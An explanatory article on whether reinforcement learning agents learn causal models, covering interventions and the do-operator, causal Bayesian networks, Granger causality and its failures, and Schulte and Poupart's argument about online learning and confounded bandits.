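# Can reinforcement learning agents learn causal models? Interventional prediction, causal inference and explanation

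## Agents, interventions and causal models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A causal model describes some part of the world, including what would happen if someone intervened to change it. Researchers disagree about how much of a causal model an agent acquires just by learning to act well.

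An agent in a box with a lever learns, after a few hundred presses, that pressing brings food. This is causal knowledge of a sort, since the agent can now produce food by pressing, but the agent still doesn't know why pressing works. The lever might close a switch, starting a motor that drops a pellet, or it might click, and a keeper in the next room who hears the click might drop the pellet by hand. The agent's experience is the same in both cases until the keeper goes home, when pressing stops bringing food in the second case.

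Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that some researchers have argued human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, yet agents that never explicitly learn a causal model already adapt to a wide range of tasks. Either these agents have learned causal models implicitly, or they adapt by some other means.

### The agent's loop

At each step, the agent receives some representation of the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action*, and then receives a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. For a robot that collects empty cans, the state might be its battery charge, the actions might be to search, wait or recharge, and the reward might be one point per can. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over the long run, so the robot may be better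 off stopping to recharge even while it is finding cans.

The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. If the robot searches on a full battery, for instance, the battery may stay high or run low, each with some probability. The standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, requires that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A state must therefore include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

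An agent can do well without storing the transition function. Suppose a rat in a maze turns left or right twice and ends at one of four boxes. The two boxes on the left branch hold 0 and 4 units of food, and the two on the right branch hold 2 and 3. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each turn at each junction, the most food it can expect after that turn, and takes the turn with the higher number. A *model-based* learner stores where each turn leads and what each box holds, and chooses its route by going through the possible paths. Both end up at the box with 4 units, so an observer couldn't tell which learner was which by watching them run the maze.

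If each learner is then placed directly in that box and finds 1 unit there instead of 4, the model-based learner changes one entry, plans again and switches to the right branch, where it can get 3. The model-free learner has to walk the maze again, possibly many times, before its stored numbers reflect the change. The model-based learner has an *action-effect model*, which predicts the results of the agent's own actions and may or may not represent how those results come about. Its map of the maze records where a left turn leads but not why, and the lever agent's knowledge of pellets could be just as limited.

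### Seeing and doing

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses visits to the doctor to distinguish two probabilities. P(Illness | Visit) is the probability that a person who has gone to the doctor is ill, and it is much higher than P(Illness), the rate in the general population. P(Illness | do(Visit)) is the probability that a person is ill if somebody makes them go, and it equals P(Illness), because going to the doctor does not affect whether they are ill. An agent that confused the two probabilities would avoid doctors to reduce its chance of being ill.

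The *do-operator*, written do(X = x), represents an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, people usually go to the doctor because they are ill, so a visit is evidence of illness. If someone else decides who goes, regardless of whether they are ill, a visit is no longer evidence of illness. *Interventional prediction* means predicting what follows when a variable is set from outside, rather than when it is only observed to have a value.

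Rats behave as if they distinguished between observing an event and causing it. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, used 20 rats to repeat an experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues. The rats first learned that a light came before a tone and then, separately, that the light came before food. If the light causes both, a tone with no other apparent cause suggests that food may be available. In the test, half the rats had a lever that sounded the tone, while each of their partners heard the same tones at the same times, regardless of its own actions. The rats that sounded the tone themselves checked the food trough less than their partners did, as if they attributed the tone to the lever rather than the light.

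Researchers disagree about what explains this behaviour in rats. Blaisdell and colleagues took it as evidence that rats reason with causal models. Dwyer and colleagues replied that a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to visit the trough. Bowers and Timberlake continuously tracked lever contact, trough visits and movement around the box, and found patterns that fit neither account. They suggest that a rat presses the lever at a momentary peak of feeding motivation, and so behaves differently from a rat that hears the tone at some other time. The causal model's prediction held throughout. So it can be unclear whether an animal has a causal model even when its behaviour matches one, and researchers face the same difficulty with trained agents.

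### Graphs, networks and equations

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The *parents* of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X.

A *Bayesian network* is a graph with arrows from parent variables to the variables that depend on them, together with the probability of each variable given its parents. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of any complete combination of values. The probabilities alone do not determine which way the arrows point. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with fire and smoke. A network with an arrow from fire to smoke can represent exactly the same data as one with the arrow reversed, even though putting out the fire stops the smoke and clearing the smoke does not affect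 the fire. In a *causal Bayesian network*, the arrows follow the actual direction of influence, so the network can be used to work out the result of any intervention.

The rule for working it out is the *truncated factorisation* formula. Write paᵢ for the values of the parents of the variable Vᵢ. With nobody intervening,

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Under do(X = x), the factor for X drops out, because the parents of X no longer have any say in its value:

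P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This holds for combinations in which X has the value x, and X also takes the value x wherever it appears as a parent. Every other combination has probability zero.

Adding just one variable to the doctor example is enough to show how the formula works. Let I be illness, V a visit to the doctor and B being in bed a week later. Illness affects both the visit and the later state, and the visit affects the later state through treatment, so the arrows are I → V, I → B and V → B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people are ill, and that 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people visit the doctor. Among ill people, 30% of those who visited the doctor and 50% of those who did not are in bed a week later. Healthy people are never in bed.

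Without an intervention, the probability of any combination is P(i) × P(v | i) × P(b | i, v). People who are both ill and at the doctor's make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population, and healthy visitors make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so two visitors in three are ill. The share of visitors in bed a week later is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. The intervention do(V = visit) removes the factor P(v | i), which leaves P(i) × P(b | i, visit). Summing over the ill and the healthy gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06 of being in bed a week later. The same two calculations for people who stay away complete the table.

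| | In bed a week later, as observed | In bed a week later, under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 20% | 6% |
| No visit | 2.6% | 10% |

If everybody visited a doctor, 6% of people would be in bed, compared with 10% if nobody did. These figures can be calculated without an experiment from observed frequencies and the causal graph, provided that somebody has recorded who was ill. Anyone who relied only on the association between visiting a doctor and being in bed would wrongly conclude that the visits put people in bed.

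A *structural causal model* replaces the probabilities with equations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it by its background variables, which the model leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over them, the variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that sets its value from other variables. All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant or a new policy and leaves the other functions unchanged.

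Their own example is a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. The background variable is a patient's age U, scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to everyone with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. Treatment 1 lowers that cutoff by a fixed amount, say to 0.3. An onlooker sees treatment 0 fail every time, because only the oldest patients get it, and sees 37.5% of patients recover on treatment 1. If the physician instead gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1.

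In the same example, an agent that knew only the correct graph could not tell which treatment to choose. If treatment 1 raised the cutoff instead of lowering it, the arrows would stay the same, but the other treatment would become the better one.

### Which causal knowledge?

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

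- *Association* concerns what seeing X reveals about Y, written P(y | x), as when a symptom points to a disease.
- *Intervention* concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X, written P(y | do(x)), as when a person with a headache wonders whether aspirin would cure it.
- *Counterfactual* questions concern what Y would have been in a case already observed, had X been different, as when the headache has gone and the person wonders whether the aspirin did it.

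Answers at a higher level can be used to answer questions at lower levels, but the reverse is generally not possible. The causal hierarchy theorem later made this limit precise. In the clinic example, the equations let us answer a counterfactual question about a patient with U = 0.35 who got treatment 1 and did not recover. That patient would have recovered on treatment 0. We can't identify the patient from the recovery rates of 40% and 30% alone.

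Pearl argued in 2018 that the learning machines of the time worked almost entirely at the level of association. In the same paper, he granted that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out their actions, as children do in play. Later work builds on that concession. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places the simplest reinforcement learning problems at the level of intervention. In these problems, called multi-armed bandits, an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise treat questions about the effects of actions as typical of reinforcement learning.

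However, they warn that a probability can look like an entry in a transition function without predicting what the agent's own action will do. In an imaginary store, a manager decides each day whether to restock, and unrecorded operating errors affect both the decision and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, an empty store that orders nothing has a 0.1 chance of being full the next day. If an outside agent imposes the decision to order nothing, the chance is 0.82, and only this second number predicts the effect of the agent's action. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a single set of transition probabilities and rewards describes only one of Pearl's three levels, while a structural causal model covers all of them.

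A researcher or an agent doing *causal inference* derives the effects of interventions from data and stated assumptions, usually without performing those interventions. *Causal discovery* means working out the causal graph itself from data. The table of doctor's visits was a small example of causal inference, with the graph given in advance. Discovery is harder because, as with fire and smoke, the data can fit an arrow in either direction equally well.

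Suppose an agent in a box learns by pressing a lever that food follows. If predicting the effects of its own actions counts as causal knowledge, the agent has some. It might also use a tone to predict food even though the tone plays no part in producing it. It is much harder to tell whether the agent has learned that the lever works by making a click that prompts a keeper to bring food. Hundreds more presses in the same box may not settle this, because the agent has never pressed the lever while the keeper was out. Success with the lever also doesn't show that the agent could work out what a second lever does by watching another animal use it, particularly if that animal presses only when it can see something the agent can't. And the average result of pressing won't reveal whether a particular pellet was already on its way when the agent pressed.

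## Granger causality: what a test of temporal precedence shows

Economists can often forecast an event without knowing what causes it, just as an agent can use a tone to predict food. They have long records of prices, wages and interest rates and want to know which of these affect the others, but they can seldom run experiments. The economist Clive Granger proposed relying on the order of events. By his definition, one time series causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the available information allows. Many researchers now call this relation *Granger causality* to distinguish it from causation in the ordinary sense.

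Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, calls Granger causality perhaps the most influential explicit approach to causality in economics. Neuroscientists and ecologists use it too. Like an economist working only from observational data, an agent that watched its surroundings without acting could become an excellent forecaster and still be wrong about what its own actions would do.

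### Granger's definitions

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a definition that people could test. His version, as Shojaie and Fox (2021), in *Granger Causality*, write it, compares two forecasts of Y(t). One uses all relevant information up to time t − 1, and the other uses the same information with the past of X deleted. X causes Y if

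variance of the forecast error with the past of X < variance of the forecast error without it

In 1980 Granger gave a broader definition in terms of probabilities. X causes Y if

P(Y(t + 1) | all information up to time t) ≠ P(Y(t + 1) | the same information without X)

The 1969 and 1980 definitions can disagree. Suppose the past of X shows whether a share price will move sharply that day, but not whether it will rise or fall. The best forecast of the price is the same with or without X, so X is not a cause under the 1969 definition, but it is under the 1980 one because its past changes the probabilities of large movements.

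*A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) lists the assumptions Granger attached to the 1980 definition: the future cannot cause the past, causal relations keep the same direction over time, and the stock of information contains no variable that is an exact function of others. The last assumption is important below. Neither definition covers what would happen if somebody changed X.

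### The test step by step

A researcher who wants to know whether X Granger-causes Y usually proceeds as follows:

1. Choose how many past values to use, say the last two of each series.
2. Fit an equation that forecasts Y from its own past values alone, and add up the squares of its errors. Call the total RSS₁.
3. Fit a longer equation that also uses past values of X, and add up its squared errors in the same way. Call the total RSS₂.
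4. Check whether the errors shrank by more than chance would explain.

The last step is necessary because extra terms always reduce the errors at least slightly on the data used for fitting. The usual yardstick is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (r − s)] / [RSS₂ / (T − r)]

where T is the number of observations, and r and s are the numbers of coefficients in the longer and shorter equations. If F is large enough, the researcher concludes that X Granger-causes Y. Swapping the two series and repeating the steps tests the opposite direction.

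Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued for a stricter comparison in their study of whether advertising drives consumption or the other way round. They judged the equations by how well they forecast data not used to fit them.

### Forecasts without effects

Granger's definitions require all relevant information, which nobody has. The econometrician David Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, adds that even someone who had it could never know it was complete. In practice, researchers use the series they have recorded, often only two.

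To see what can go wrong, suppose that rain over a range of hills feeds two rivers. Let Z(t) be the rainfall on day t, X(t) the level of the first river and Y(t) the level of the second, all measured as departures from their averages. The first river responds after one day and the second after two:

X(t) = Z(t − 1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t − 2) + noise

One day's rain is unrelated to another's, the noise terms are independent of everything else, and the rain and both noise terms have variance 1.

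The second river's own past doesn't help to forecast its level, since each day's level depends on a different day's rain. The best forecast from that past is the average, with an error variance of 1 + 1 = 2. But yesterday's level of the first river, X(t − 1), equals Z(t − 2), the rain about to reach the second river, plus noise. Half the variance of X(t − 1) comes from rain and half from noise, so the best forecast of Y(t) is half of X(t − 1). The error variance falls by the squared covariance of the two levels divided by the variance of X, which is 1²/2, leaving 1.5.

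| Past values used to forecast Y | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Y | 2 |
| Y and X | 1.5 |
| Y and Z | 1 |
| Y, X and Z | 1 |

By the two-series test, the first river Granger-causes the second. With 100 days of data, F would be about 33, and the usual standard requires only about 4. With 1,000 days it would be about 333, so collecting more data would only make the researcher more confident. Yet if engineers raised the first river 10 units above its average, the equation would forecast a rise of 5 units in the second river, but the second river wouldn't respond. Under Granger's full definition, the first river doesn't cause the second, because it adds nothing to the forecast once the rainfall record is included, as the bottom two rows of the table show.

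Statisticians call an unrecorded common cause such as the rain a *confounder*. Its effect on a Granger test depends on when it reaches each series. Shojaie and Fox simulated a series that drives two others, which do not affect each other. When the driving series reached one of them a step earlier, a test of only the two driven series wrongly indicated that this one caused the other. When they swapped the delays, the apparent direction of causation reversed.

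Recording more series, the obvious remedy, can create new false links. Suppose that a reservoir releases water into the first river, so that X(t) = Z(t − 1) + W(t − 1) + noise, where W is the amount released and also has variance 1. The second river is as before, and still nobody records the rain. Releases don't affect the second river and, on their own, don't help forecast it. But subtracting the amount released from the level of the first river gives a better estimate of how much it rained. The past of X now cuts the error variance for Y from 2 to about 1.67, and adding the past of W cuts it to 1.5. The reservoir therefore Granger-causes the second river, given these three series. This example is simplified from one in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012).

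Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, proposes keeping a link only if it appears both when the two series are tested alone and when all the others are taken into account. This rule would correctly drop the reservoir, but it would keep the false link between the rivers, which appears in both tests as long as the rain goes unrecorded. Adedayo assumes that the recorded series include everything relevant, so the rule isn't meant for this case, where researchers most need help.

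Other false links come from how researchers collect and model the data. Granger pointed out in 1969 that two series can seem to affect each other instantly because they were recorded too slowly. Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, add that noisy measurements can both create false links and hide real ones. Hendry describes two unrelated series whose average levels shift together, perhaps because of a change in economic policy. If the researcher's equations assume constant levels, the past of one series will seem to help forecast the other, because it tracks the shift that the equations leave out. Shojaie and Fox recall a 1982 commentary that used Granger's method to show that US gross national product causes sunspots. A rebuttal the next year suggested that a different model would have led to a different conclusion.

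### Effects without forecasts

The test can also miss an effect that is really there. Hoover gives the example of a ship in heavy seas. Let D(t) be the push of the waves, X(t) the position of the rudder, and Y(t + 1) how far the ship then turns off course:

Y(t + 1) = X(t) + D(t) + noise

A perfect helmsman feels each push and cancels it exactly, setting X(t) = −D(t), so Y(t + 1) is only noise. Given a record of the rudder and the ship's course, the rudder's past would not help forecast the course. Yet if a passenger grabbed the wheel and set X to 5, the ship would turn by 5 units on average.

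Unlike recording the rain in the river example, recording the waves does not solve the problem here, because the rudder is an exact function of the waves. Once the forecast uses one of them, adding the other cannot improve it. Granger excluded this kind of redundancy by assumption in 1980.

A less precise helmsman would make the rudder's effect easier to detect. Suppose that the rudder's position also includes small random slips with variance 0.01, and that the waves and the other noise each have variance 1. Without the rudder's past, the error variance for the course is 1.01. With a record of both rudder and waves it falls to 1, because the difference between them reveals each slip, and each slip turns the ship. With a record of the rudder alone it falls only to about 1.0099, a change that would take an enormous amount of data to detect. The slips work like small experiments, and deliberately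 randomised actions use the same principle on a larger scale. Like the helmsman, a skilled agent may counteract disturbances so well that a record of its behaviour shows hardly any association between its actions and whatever it is holding steady.

Hoover also gives the general algebra, in which X and Y may affect each other both immediately and after one step:

Y(t) = θX(t) + β₁₁Y(t − 1) + β₁₂X(t − 1) + noise

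X(t) = γY(t) + β₂₁Y(t − 1) + β₂₂X(t − 1) + noise

When a researcher forecasts Y from past values alone, the coefficient on X(t − 1) is (β₁₂ + θβ₂₂) / (1 − θγ). This is zero if, for example, θ = 1, β₂₂ = 0.5 and β₁₂ = −0.5. A rise in X then raises Y at once, and half of the rise persists to the next step, where its immediate effect on Y cancels the delayed effect of the original rise. Hoover notes that such conditions arise commonly when economists work out optimal control. The coefficient is also zero if β₁₂ and β₂₂ are both zero and θ is not. X then affects Y, but only within a single recording interval.

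A Granger test can also fail to detect an effect when a system has no randomness. Yuan and Shou describe two series in which each completely determines the other's next value, with X(t) = Y(t − 1) and Y(t) = X(t − 1). But X(t) also equals X(t − 2), so the past of X already forecasts X perfectly, and adding the past of Y can't improve the forecast.

### When forecasting and intervening agree

Eichler and Didelez define the effect of one time series on another in terms of an intervention. The intervention sets series X at time t, and the *average causal effect* on Y is Y's average value h steps later. They measure each series from its average, so without an intervention this value would be zero. The intervention can fix X at a chosen value, draw it at random, or set it by a rule based on past observations, much as an agent's policy does.

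They make two assumptions about the whole set of series under study:

- Whether somebody intervenes on X at time t is unrelated to everything that happened earlier, and to the values of the other series at time t.
- Given the full history up to and including time t, the future follows the same probabilities whether X reached its value naturally or somebody put it there.

The rivers violate the second assumption if the set contains only X and Y. When the first river rises naturally, it has probably rained, so the second river is likely to rise too. When engineers raise the first river to the same level, its level is no longer evidence of rain. Adding the rainfall record to the set makes both assumptions true. The ship also violates the second assumption if nobody records the waves, because a hard turn of the rudder normally means there was a wave to cancel. Hoover's example of an effect within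 a single interval violates the first assumption, because changing X at time t changes Y at time t.

Under these assumptions, Eichler and Didelez draw a graph with an arrow from X to Y whenever X Granger-causes Y, given all the other series in the set. If there is no arrow, setting X has no effect on Y at the next step. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y either, setting X never affects Y. An arrow by itself shows only a potential cause. (The perfect helmsman remains an exception even with the waves on record, because the theory also requires enough randomness that no series is an exact function of the others.)

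The agreement can also be numerical. If the series depend on one another linearly and the noise is normally distributed, the effect of setting X to x* is x* multiplied by the coefficient on the latest value of X in the best forecast of Y h steps ahead. This requires the effect to be *identifiable* from the recorded series, meaning that the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. The series don't have to include every relevant variable, but they must account for every route by which X and Y could be associated other than through the effect of X on Y (the back-door criterion).

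Suppose that a channel now carries some water from the first river to the second, so that Y(t) = Z(t − 2) + 0.5X(t − 1) + noise. The reservoir still feeds the first river, and the rain still goes unrecorded. In the equation that best forecasts the second river, the coefficient on X(t − 1) is 1, twice the true effect. The coefficient on W(t − 2), the water released two days earlier, is −0.5, although releasing water into the first river does not lower the second. An engineer would be wrong to read either coefficient as an effect, but can use them together to calculate what a release does to the second river after two days. A release of one unit raises the first river by 1, so the two terms contribute 1 and −0.5, for a total of 0.5. This is correct, since half of the extra water crosses the channel. The errors cancel because the hidden rain has no influence on the releases.

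Eichler and Didelez also give conditions for recovering an effect when a hidden variable is associated with both X and Y. Their method follows the effect through a third series that lies between X and Y. In all these cases, estimating an effect from the forecasting equation requires assumptions about the variables it omits.

### Is the test worth running?

Granger's critics have long complained that his definition isn't what people mean by "cause". According to Maziarz, Granger replied that a lecturer who used "x³" to mean what everyone else calls cos x would be unpopular with students but would not be making a logical mistake. Granger is right about the logic, but a government that wants to know whether raising interest rates will lower inflation needs the ordinary meaning of "cause".

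Hendry defends the test without claiming that it reveals causes. He writes that testing whether past values of one variable matter when added to a model cannot reveal causality or its absence, unless the model somehow includes every relevant variable. He nevertheless finds that the results matter in ten areas of economic modelling. For example, a central bank might forecast inflation over the next two years by assuming a particular path for interest rates. Taking this path as given is legitimate only if past inflation does not help to forecast interest rates. If it does, rates will respond to inflation and leave the assumed path. Granger's test suits this question because it is about forecasting. Hendry adds that the policy will work only if interest rates actually affect inflation, and the bank needs other evidence for that.

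Maziarz argues that a researcher who knows nothing else about two series can learn nothing about causes from any result of the test. If X seems to cause Y and not the reverse, a third variable may be driving both, or Y may actually cause X. For instance, firms that correctly foresee inflation might stock up in advance, so their purchases would predict the price rises even though the expected rises caused the purchases. If each series seems to cause the other, the reason may be a common cause or infrequent recording. If neither seems to cause the other, the relationship may be nonlinear or indirect. Results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Maziarz cites a study of national income and energy use in South Korea in which one model showed no significant relationship and another showed a strong one in both directions.

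Granger had conceded part of this in 1988, when he wrote that he had in mind only variables for which the researcher already has some reason to expect causation. Maziarz takes this as support, but also requires theoretical knowledge of the mechanism that connects the two series. The results of Eichler and Didelez suggest that this requirement is too strict. A researcher needs grounds for thinking that no hidden variable is producing the association, and can have them without knowing the mechanism, for example by setting X with a coin toss. But Maziarz is right about a researcher who has only the two records, because the river data would look the same if the first river did affect the second.

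### Adding interventions to the analysis

Some recent methods look for Granger links in data from several environments, where interventions in some environments have changed how the series affect one another. Unlike do(X = x), which cuts a series off from its usual causes, these interventions only change how strongly one series responds to another.

*Learning Flexible Time-windowed Granger Causality Integrating Heterogeneous Interventional Time Series Data* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduces IGC, a method for cases in which nobody knows which environments or links the interventions affected. IGC fits one set of links common to all environments and a separate set of changes for each environment, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary links and changes to zero. In simulations with 20 series and linear effects, IGC was wrong on average about 18 of the 400 possible links (including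 links from a series to itself), compared with 65 for the best rival and 193 for a standard linear Granger analysis, which is about as bad as guessing. Some of the gap between IGC and the standard analysis arises because the standard analysis assumes that the links stay the same throughout, while the simulated interventions changed them partway through.

Zhang and colleagues also tried IGC on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulator of a chemical plant, with 33 variables. IGC classified 96.8% of possible links correctly, but true links are so rare in this plant that another method matched that figure without finding any. IGC found 29% of the true links. On a score that also penalises false links, it got 0.10 out of 1, and three other methods did better, the best with 0.15.

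IGC does not deal with confounders. The same researchers address them in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), with a method called GRACE. GRACE looks for links that change between environments, although researchers often trust a link more if it is equally strong in all of them. Stability can mislead because, if the rain feeds both rivers in the same way everywhere, the false link between them will be just as stable as a real one. If an intervention weakens a real link in a few environments, the link's coefficient drops there, while the coefficient of a false link created by a stable confounder stays the same.

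For linear systems, Zhang and colleagues proved that this approach picks out the right environments if the intervention affects at least one of them but fewer than half, and if its effect is large enough. They assume that the confounder's contribution is the same everywhere and that interventions only alter links that already exist. Under those assumptions, a link that changes must be real, but the approach can't confirm a real link that no intervention altered.

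Their simulations show the need for a majority. They used five environments and a link with a true strength of 0.5, which an intervention cut to 0.05 in some environments. GRACE estimated the shared strength at 0.49 when the intervention affected one environment, 0.36 when it affected two, and 0.07 when it affected three. In the last case, it treated the altered link as the normal one.

Zhang and colleagues scored GRACE by how well it ranked true links above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In linear simulations with a confounder, GRACE scored 1.00 and standard Granger analysis 0.67. On the chemical plant simulator, with one variable hidden and the plant's faults serving as interventions, GRACE scored 0.81 and standard Granger analysis 0.62. In a test close to the rain example, they hid a river that fed others in measurements from German rivers. GRACE scored 0.90 there,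 and standard Granger analysis scored 0.51.

These are large improvements in recovering a known graph, but a more direct check would be to change one series in a real system and see whether the series it points to in the graph respond. The faults in the chemical plant are simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say that the regime changes in their data only stand in for controlled interventions. For some of the river tests, they compared dry periods with a period of extreme rainfall. A flood raises many rivers at once, so it can't show what would happen if an engineer raised just one.

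## Interventional prediction: when experience reveals the effects of actions

An engineer who can raise the level of one river and watch another doesn't need Granger tests to find out whether the first affects the second. A reinforcement learning agent is usually in the same position, since it acts and then sees what follows. But it still learns frequencies from its experience. If an agent has pressed a lever 200 times while a light was on and got food 150 times, it estimates the probability of food as 75%. This is an estimate of P(outcome | state, action), but to choose well the agent needs P(outcome | state, do(action)).

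The two kinds of probability differed greatly in the doctor example, but Schulte and Poupart argue that they are equal for an agent that learns from its own actions. If so, the agent can predict the effects of those actions without a causal graph.

### Why an agent's own experience can be enough

The next state and the reward come after the action, so they can't have caused it. If an action and an outcome are correlated in a given state, either the action affects the outcome or something earlier affects both.

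To rule out a hidden common cause, Schulte and Poupart add the premise that an agent learning *online*, from its own ongoing interaction, has access to the causes of its own choices. The agent's policy selects an action based on its observations, and perhaps its memory of earlier ones, and the agent can record all these inputs. It may also draw a random number, but that number affects only the action. So no hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, and any association that remains between them in a given state is the action's effect.

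Their lemma makes this exact. Let A be the action, Y the outcome, and X a set of observed variables that includes every parent of A. Then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

This follows from the truncated factorisation formula, in which an intervention on A removes the factor P(a | parents of A) from the product. When the values of all the parents are known, this factor is a single number, such as 0.3 for a policy that presses the lever 30% of the time in that situation. A conditional probability is one sum of products divided by another, and this number appears in every product, so it cancels, and removing it does not change the conditional probability.

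X has to include the agent's memory if the policy uses it. Suppose a driving agent sees a sign warning of ice and therefore brakes gently for the next minute. If X includes only the current view, which no longer shows the sign, gentle braking will seem to cause skids. Schulte and Poupart avoid this by including the agent's beliefs in X. These are the probabilities it assigns to things it can't see, based on its past observations and actions.

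### Learning from someone else's record

An agent learns *offline* when it learns from a fixed record of behaviour, often somebody else's. Schulte and Poupart's test for such a record is *observation-equivalence*, which holds if the policy that produced the data and the policy the agent is learning use the same observations. The learner then observes every cause of the recorded actions, so the lemma applies.

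Online learning passes the test, even when the agent learns from stored data that its own earlier policies generated, because those policies had the same inputs as the current one. *On-policy* learning also passes, because the agent evaluates the same policy that produced the data.

An offline learner can also learn the effects of actions if it observes the whole situation. The Go program AlphaGo began its training on recorded games between masters, and the whole position is visible on a Go board. A learner can safely work out from such games what the board looks like after each move. But counting how often each opening leads to a win can mislead it, because strong players may favour one opening and win because of their strength, which isn't visible on the board.

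Observation-equivalence fails when an offline learner observes less than the agent it learns from. In an example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, a driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front. A drone filming the traffic records the cars' positions but not their tail lights. For a learner with only the drone's data, the tail light is a confounder because it affects the braking and also signals danger ahead.

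*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), the published version of the argument, gives a looser condition. The learner must be able to execute the policy that produced the data, so it must observe at least everything that policy uses. Observing more does no harm, provided the extra observations come before the action.

### The player and the coach

Schulte and Poupart's main example is a hockey or soccer player whose health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. Their player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. For a less extreme version with invented numbers, suppose that all players are close to the goal and half are healthy. Healthy players shoot 80% of the time and score on 50% of their shots. Injured players shoot 20% of the time and score on 10% of their shots.

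Healthy players who shoot make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all players, and injured players who shoot make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Healthy players therefore take four in five shots, and an observer who can't tell who is injured sees 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of shots score. If a coach made everyone shoot, healthy players would take only half the shots, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% would score.

| What the learner knows | Scoring rate when players choose to shoot | Scoring rate when everyone has to shoot |
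|---|---|---|
| The player is healthy | 50% | 50% |
| The player is injured | 10% | 10% |
| Nothing about health | 42% | 30% |

A player learning from experience is in one of the top two rows and gets the right answer either way. The general formulas, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give them, are

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)

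E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

where E[R] is the average reward and u is the hidden variable, here health. Only the weights differ. The observer weights the two scoring rates by the share of healthy players among those who shoot, and the coach needs their share among all players.

In slides for a talk on their paper, Schulte and Poupart imagine a coach who sees a rival team score on half of its shots from close range. The coach tells the team to shoot whenever they get close, sees only a quarter of the shots go in, and concludes that the players must be worse than the rivals. With the numbers above, the extra shots lower the scoring rate. Four in five of the players who would not have chosen to shoot are injured, and this group scores on 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of the shots they have to take. The overall 30% is the average of this 18% and the 42% for players who would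 have shot anyway.

The coach could correct the 42% figure using injury records. Without them, the coach could toss a coin each time to decide whether a player must shoot. Healthy and injured players would then be equally likely to shoot, and about 30% of the shots would score. Reinforcement learning agents often use the same method, called *randomised exploration*. In a common version, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise follows its current policy.

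### A gambler who doesn't know why

People often don't know what drives their choices, and an agent might not either. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino that profits from this. The casino has two slot machines, and it has found that which one a gambler goes for depends only on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the gamblers don't know that either affects their choice. The machines can sense drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. An asterisk marks the machine the gambler is drawn to.

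| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors test them by recruiting gamblers and assigning them to machines at random. Under random assignment, each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time, so the casino passes the inspection.

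So P(win | machine) is 15% and P(win | do(machine)) is 30%, even though each gambler could have learned the 15% from personal experience. This looks like a counterexample to Schulte and Poupart, but the gamblers don't have access to the causes of their choices.

Randomising removes the confounding because the inspectors' assignments don't depend on drink or blinking lights. Their 30% therefore correctly estimates what each machine pays on average when somebody else picks it. An agent that explores at random will find the same figure, whether or not it understands its own inclinations.

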